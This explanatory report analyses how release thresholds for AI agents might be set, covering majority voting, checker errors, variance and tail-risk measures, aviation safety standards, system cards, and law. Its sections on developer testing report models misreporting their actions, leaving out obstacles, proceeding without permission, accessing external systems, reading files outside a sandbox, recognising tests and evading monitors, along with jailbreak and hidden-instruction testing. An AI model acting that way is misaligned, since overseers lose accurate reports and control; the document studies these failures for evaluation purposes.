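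Majority voting lowers accuracy on tasks where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote over five runs is right 32% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured this effect with 64 answers to each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
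| Average accuracy, one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 answers | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |

The average rose because a few questions gained a lot, by up to 70 percentage points. Voting pushes the success rate on each task towards 0 or 100%, so it turns variance between runs into variance between tasks. A passenger whose unusual request had a 40% chance of a correct answer each time might then get a wrong answer almost every time.

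These are small models answering very hard questions, and stronger models have fewer tasks of this kind. Althoubi found that fewer than half of eight answers were right on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. On MATH500, a vote over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Giving more weight to confident answers did not clearly beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark.

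Retries are also only as good as the checker. Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p, and the checker accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. Iyengar shows that, as the number of attempts grows, the chance of submitting a right answer approaches

τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

If the checker accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones, retries can raise Model B's accuracy to at most 95%. On a task that the model solves 10% of the time, the limit is 36%. After a single attempt, the system would submit a right answer 10% of the time and a wrong one 18% of the time, and could leave the other 72% to a person. With unlimited retries, it would submit a wrong answer 64% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern in programming tests. If wrong answers that pass the tests count against the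 system, more attempts soon stop helping and then make results worse, because the tasks that remain unsolved are the ones where a false pass is most likely.

Adding more checkers may not solve this. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH500 were marked correct by at least six of the eight language models used as checkers.

Five runs also cost about five times as much as one, which is trivial for a short reply but not for an agent that works for hours. If the action can wait, the airline can have the agent propose a refund five times, take a vote among the proposals and pay only one refund. This doesn't work if the agent has to act to find out what to do next, for example by emailing a passenger and waiting for the reply.

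### Why variance is a poor penalty

A release rule that adds a variance penalty to the average loss would sometimes select a system that is never better and often worse. Suppose one system always has a loss of 1, while another has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the score is the average loss plus λ times the variance, the first system scores 1 and the second scores 0.5 + 0.25λ. For any λ above 2, the first system has the lower score and would be selected.

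This happens because variance penalizes an unexpectedly good result as much as an unexpectedly poor one. The penalty also depends on the unit of measurement, because variance grows with the square of the loss. If each loss is $50 instead of 1, the rule chooses the certain loss for any λ above 0.04.

A limit on run variance could block the release of an improved model. If the old version of a model always failed a task and the new version solves it half the time, outcome consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0. Comparing variance only between models with the same average loss would avoid the worst cases, but it would still not distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones.

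### Limits on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, avoids this flaw because a system that never loses more than another can't have a higher CVaR. In the coin example, both systems have a CVaR of 1 over the worst half of outcomes or any smaller fraction, and the coin toss has the lower CVaR over any larger fraction.

A hard limit instead sets a maximum probability for failures above a certain severity. Unlike CVaR, it doesn't require the airline to express a privacy breach and a wrong refund in the same unit. But it treats all failures above that severity alike, so the leak of one passenger's record counts as much as the leak of every record. Both rules require someone to choose a threshold, and both need far more test runs than an average does. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million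 runs without a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues treat any deterioration in their safety scores as a hard constraint. Taken literally, this is too strict for small tests, where one extra violation can easily be due to chance.

A strict limit can also delay a model that would reduce harm. Suppose the airline's employees expose a passenger's private data once in 10,000 requests and a new model would do so once in 100,000. At 100,000 requests a month, each month of delay causes nine extra breaches on average. If the airline insists on a rate below one in a million, it will never adopt the model. If it only requires the model to be better than its employees, it needs about 30,000 test runs without a breach, and the model has a 74% chance of passing.

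Comparing rates this way leaves out whether failures happen at the same time. Employees usually make such mistakes one at a time, while a single flaw in a widely used model could expose data at many companies on the same day. A developer therefore has more reason than any one customer to set a strict limit.

### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose minimum levels of consistency and safety that rise with an agent's autonomy. If a person approves each action, an inconsistent suggestion is mostly an annoyance, but when the agent acts alone, every failure reaches the customer. The minimums would also depend on the job. A coding agent that can delete files, for example, would have to meet stricter safety requirements.

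The more errors the reviewer catches, the lower the threshold can be. Suppose the airline tolerates wrong refunds in 1% of cases. With a reviewer who catches nine out of ten errors, the agent can be wrong 10% of the time. If the reviewer catches only half, the agent can be wrong 2% of the time, which is not much more than the 1% it would be allowed without a reviewer.

Human review tends to weaken as agents produce more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that review capacity does not grow with the number of code changes agents can write. It also describes research in which people were more engaged in checking AI output when checking took less effort or the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. An agent with an overworked reviewer is therefore more autonomous than it looks, and its release threshold should depend on how many errors the reviewer catches.

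The proposal works best if the thresholds apply to the whole system. Model B might fail a consistency threshold on its own but pass it when the system chooses an answer by a vote over five runs. Accuracy needs a threshold too, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures. They say a good score should be necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

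### How far the comparison with safety engineering goes

The proposal is modeled on aviation and industrial safety, and Rabanser and colleagues cite numerical limits from both. For industry, they cite IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and say its strictest level, SIL 4, requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. But according to a guide from the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, when a safety function has to act at most once a year, SIL 4 covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 each time it has to act. The actual limit is ten times looser than the one they cite. For functions that act more often, as an airline's agent would, the standard sets limits per hour instead.

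These limits also apply to a safety function, which is much narrower than an agent. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, explains that a safety function protects against one specific hazardous event. For example, the barriers at a railway crossing have to come down when a train approaches. The closest equivalent for an airline would be a program that blocks refunds above the ticket price, not the agent that talks to passengers.

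Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), applies this number to each type of catastrophic failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the target for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. That risk is divided among an assumed 100 types of failure that could cause an accident on a large aircraft. Applying the number to a language model would require a similar list of failures to divide the risk among.

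The FAA's limits get stricter as the harm increases.

| Severity | Typical effect | Most frequent acceptable rate, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

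Failures that only inconvenience passengers have no limit. A similar scale would suit an airline's agent better than a single accuracy threshold, because it could allow clumsy replies while strictly limiting data leaks. But engineering alone can't determine the limits. Ladkin notes that IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society" without specifying who decides what these are.

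Aircraft makers can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours by testing, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure, so they rely heavily on design. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, which means more than one thing has to go wrong. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours.

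This calculation doesn't apply to two copies of a language model. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their failure rates can't simply be multiplied. A second copy that reviews refunds may make the same mistake as the first. An ordinary program that enforces a maximum amount is a better safeguard because it fails for different reasons. The rule against single points of failure therefore transfers to AI more easily than the failure rates do.

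The comparison with aircraft is weakest where an agent's task has no clear boundaries. An aircraft system has to work within the conditions listed in the flight manual, and certification standards limit how severe the weather in the analysis has to be. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents lack such a framework. In classical engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. For an agent, it is unclear what counts as a failure, because it can reach the right result in an unsafe way. The conditions are also hard to state, because the agent may meet websites and instructions that nobody foresaw, and its software and data keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present their scores as a first step towards formal limits.

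Pan and colleagues are more confident that existing methods can be adapted. They require a definition of failure, a description of the intended operating conditions, and evidence from the exact system in use. If the model, the prompt or a tool changes, the company must retest the affected parts. An airline could do this for refunds, since it knows its own rules and can limit what the agent does, but the developer of a general assistant can't describe all its uses in this way.

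The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to define suitable test scenarios. It requires particular design features or specific demonstrations instead. A comparable rule for a general assistant might require a person to approve every payment or deletion, whatever the model's measured failure rate.

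## What developers and regulators check before release

Leading AI developers test much more than accuracy before they release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often their models break rules and how often attacks on them succeed, and OpenAI has cancelled a release because of poor results on safety tests. It cited the model's misbehaviour, not how much its behaviour varied from run to run.

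### What the system cards measure

Developers publish a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, when they release the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains averages, a worst-case score and comparisons with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the overall alignment risk in words, while a September card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a rate of incidents.

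| Developer | What it tested or monitored | What it reports | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Share refused, with 95% intervals | Average |
| OpenAI | Repeated attacks that adapt to the model's replies | Success only if all n attacks fail | Worst of n |
| OpenAI | Malicious instructions hidden in outside content | 99.79% resisted | Average |
| OpenAI | More than 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio |
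| Anthropic | Monitored responses | Incidents in fewer than 0.01% | Rate |
| Anthropic | Alignment risk as a whole | "Very low" for Claude Fable 5, nothing new of concern for Opus 5 | Judgement |

The score for repeated attacks is the closest of these to a tail measure. It works like pass^k, but with different attacks instead of identical runs. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attack, and the attacks are independent, it has about a 90% chance of resisting all of 10 attacks and a 37% chance of resisting all of 100. Any limit on this score must therefore specify the number of attacks. OpenAI ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so the score measures the model alone.

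Resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut successful attacks by a factor of about 18. But the average doesn't show whether the same attacks succeed every time. If every attack has a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker needs about 330 attempts for an even chance of success. If instead 0.21% of attacks always work, an attacker who finds one can use it against every customer until the developer fixes the flaw.

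The 95% intervals use variance as a margin of error around an average. OpenAI also reports that Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content in image tests, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Significance is useful to report, but a release rule that blocked only significant declines would reward developers for running small tests. Suppose a model's share of unsafe answers rises from 2% to 5%. With 200 separate prompts for each version, the increase is about 1.6 times its standard error and would not count as significant. With 2,000 prompts for each, it is more than five times its standard error and would.

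OpenAI built many of the tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Hard cases help find faults, but an airline can't predict harm by multiplying such an error rate by its number of customers. The simulation is closer to real use because it draws on tasks that OpenAI's staff gave to its coding agent, Codex. Still, halving the number of serious flags could mean going from one in 50 tasks to one in 100, or from one in 5,000 to one in 10,000. Even if a simulation of this size produced no flags, it would rule out only failure rates above about one in 18,000.

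Anthropic reports the rate of incidents in monitored use and says that in these cases the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. The rate is per completion (one response from the model), and an agent may need a hundred completions for one task. If incidents were independent and occurred in 0.01% of completions, they would affect about 1% of such tasks.

### What can stop a release

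OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sorts models by what they can do. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger safeguards. Developers need to find a model's worst runs when they test its conduct, but its best runs when they test for dangerous abilities. A model that produces a working attack once in a hundred attempts has the ability even if its average is near zero.

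Some conduct tests can now stop OpenAI from using a model at all. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI says it also raised its alignment thresholds, and it restarted the run on August 28. A new model must now pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes it widely available to its staff as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise places alignment testing at the internal deployment stage, before customers have access.

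In the clearest case of a stopped release, OpenAI confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Zeff (2026) writes in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, so low accuracy was not the reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

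Both faults amount to more bad conduct, not more variation in conduct, so Zeff's report that the model "wasn't reliable enough to safely release" doesn't make the decision a variance test. A model that misreports its actions on the same 5% of tasks every time would get the same average honesty score as one that misreports them at random 5% of the time. An outsider would need the scores, the number of runs and the pass mark to apply OpenAI's standard to another model.

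OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, although some of its results were also worse than GPT-6 Astra's. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was also easier to jailbreak at first, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses.

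OpenAI therefore can't be requiring that no safety score get worse. That requirement would be too strict anyway, because some scores fall by chance. If a developer runs 40 independent tests on a model that hasn't really changed, at least one will show a decline that looks statistically significant 64% of the time. But a developer that tolerates some declines needs to say how large they may be, so that outsiders can check whether it held two models to the same standard.

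Anthropic justified releasing Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new alignment properties of concern. This kind of comparison saves work because much of the evidence about the older model still applies, but small declines can accumulate over several releases. If each of five releases is 20% more likely to fail than the one before, and each difference is too small for the tests to detect, the fifth fails about 2.5 times as often as the original.

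All these tests are less informative if a model can tell it is being tested. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten, its measured failure rate will be a tenth of the real one. More runs of the same tests won't correct that. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the model's card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

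GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. Counts of flagged behaviour may therefore understate how often a model misbehaves, although OpenAI found this evasion mainly in tests that instructed the model to avoid detection.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring consistency. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold, and "consistently" may mean only that average performance should not decline over time. Model B, which solves every task 80% of the time, could meet the requirement under that reading even though its individual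 answers are unpredictable.

The article covers AI systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as those used as safety components of certain products. An airline's refund agent would not normally count as high-risk, and general-purpose models have separate rules. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

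California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the developers of the most advanced models, but neither sets a numerical limit on variance or failure rates. Both laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. SB 53 leaves developers to describe their own thresholds. It covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and not errors like wrong refunds.

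A law of this kind can enforce a limit on variance only if a company has put one in its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. They point out that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies to account.

A company may also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as the AI Act's, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the first depends on the amount of computing power specified in law.

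Companies can also face claims over a single failure. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. A chatbot's high average accuracy with other passengers does little to help the company in such a dispute.

### NIST's draft and the Princeton comment

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on benchmark tests (AI 800-2). The draft focuses on capabilities, but it also identifies run variance and task variance as two sources of uncertainty and lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice.

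On March 31, 2026, researchers at Princeton responded with a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*. They asked NIST to make reliability a standard objective of testing, alongside capability. They pointed out that NIST's own AI risk framework already treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for every other aspect of trustworthiness.

The draft describes the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, along with tests that reword requests and make tools fail. They also want reports to give the variance on each task, the worst outcomes, and how severe the failures were. Claims about a model should state whether a person will review its work.

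The researchers warn that a test with a faulty answer key will count an agent as overconfident when it is confident and right. When they removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, the predictability scores of almost all agents improved. A threshold for reliability therefore needs a more carefully checked benchmark than a rough comparison of accuracy does.

The case for repeated runs is strong wherever consistency matters, but the researchers' protocol of five runs per task is much less suited to measuring the rate of rare, severe failures. It gives 130 runs on the 26 verified airline tasks, and even if none contained a severe failure, that would rule out only severe failure rates above about 2.3%. The comment also relies on the uncorrected scores in the Princeton preprint, but that doesn't weaken the argument that one run cannot measure consistency.

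The researchers also recommend collecting structured incident reports, as aviation does, which could reveal kinds of failure that no benchmark includes.

### What a usable threshold would need

A rule first has to define failure. Pan and colleagues count a case as a success if the system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. Suppose the airline's agent handles 80% of requests correctly, refers 15% to staff and gets 5% wrong. Its failure rate is 5% under this definition and 20% if referrals count as failures. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. This is harder to apply because, as they acknowledge, a model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer.

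The test tasks should be a random sample of the requests the system will get, with difficult cases in a separate test. Each new candidate needs fresh tasks. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and a developer independently tests 20 equally unsafe versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

The rule also has to state how many runs it requires and how many failures it allows. The table shows three ways to rule out, with 95% confidence, a severe failure rate above one in 10,000. The last column gives the chance that a model with a true rate of one in 100,000 would pass.

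| Severe failures allowed | Independent runs | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

Allowing one failure instead of none gives the same protection against an unsafe model and makes rejecting a safe one much less likely, but it requires over 50% more runs. The developer has to set the number of runs and allowed failures before testing starts. Otherwise it could keep adding runs until the result happened to be favourable.

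Limits on severe failures also require a common scale of severity. When Claude Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in an isolated test environment to read files outside it, Anthropic rated the incident low-severity. OpenAI, meanwhile, counts flags for "higher-severity" misbehaviour. Without shared definitions, a customer can't tell whether the two companies would classify the same action the same way.

A test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI repeats tests when it updates a model. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card for an October update, again covers jailbreaks, hidden instructions and deception, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers many of the same subjects for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The October card and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both include a test called "Blocker Deception", which makes it easier to track one kind of behaviour across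 releases.

The tests also change. Less than three weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and corrected health scores affected by a wrong setting. It advises readers not to compare most scores between system cards, because the graders, data and policies also change. Anyone who sets a pass mark would have to either keep using the same version of the test or set a new mark each time the test changes.

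Changes to the servers are harder for customers to notice. To detect them, an airline could keep a few hundred typical requests, run each several times at regular intervals, and repeat the full test if the decisions differed from earlier ones more than usual.
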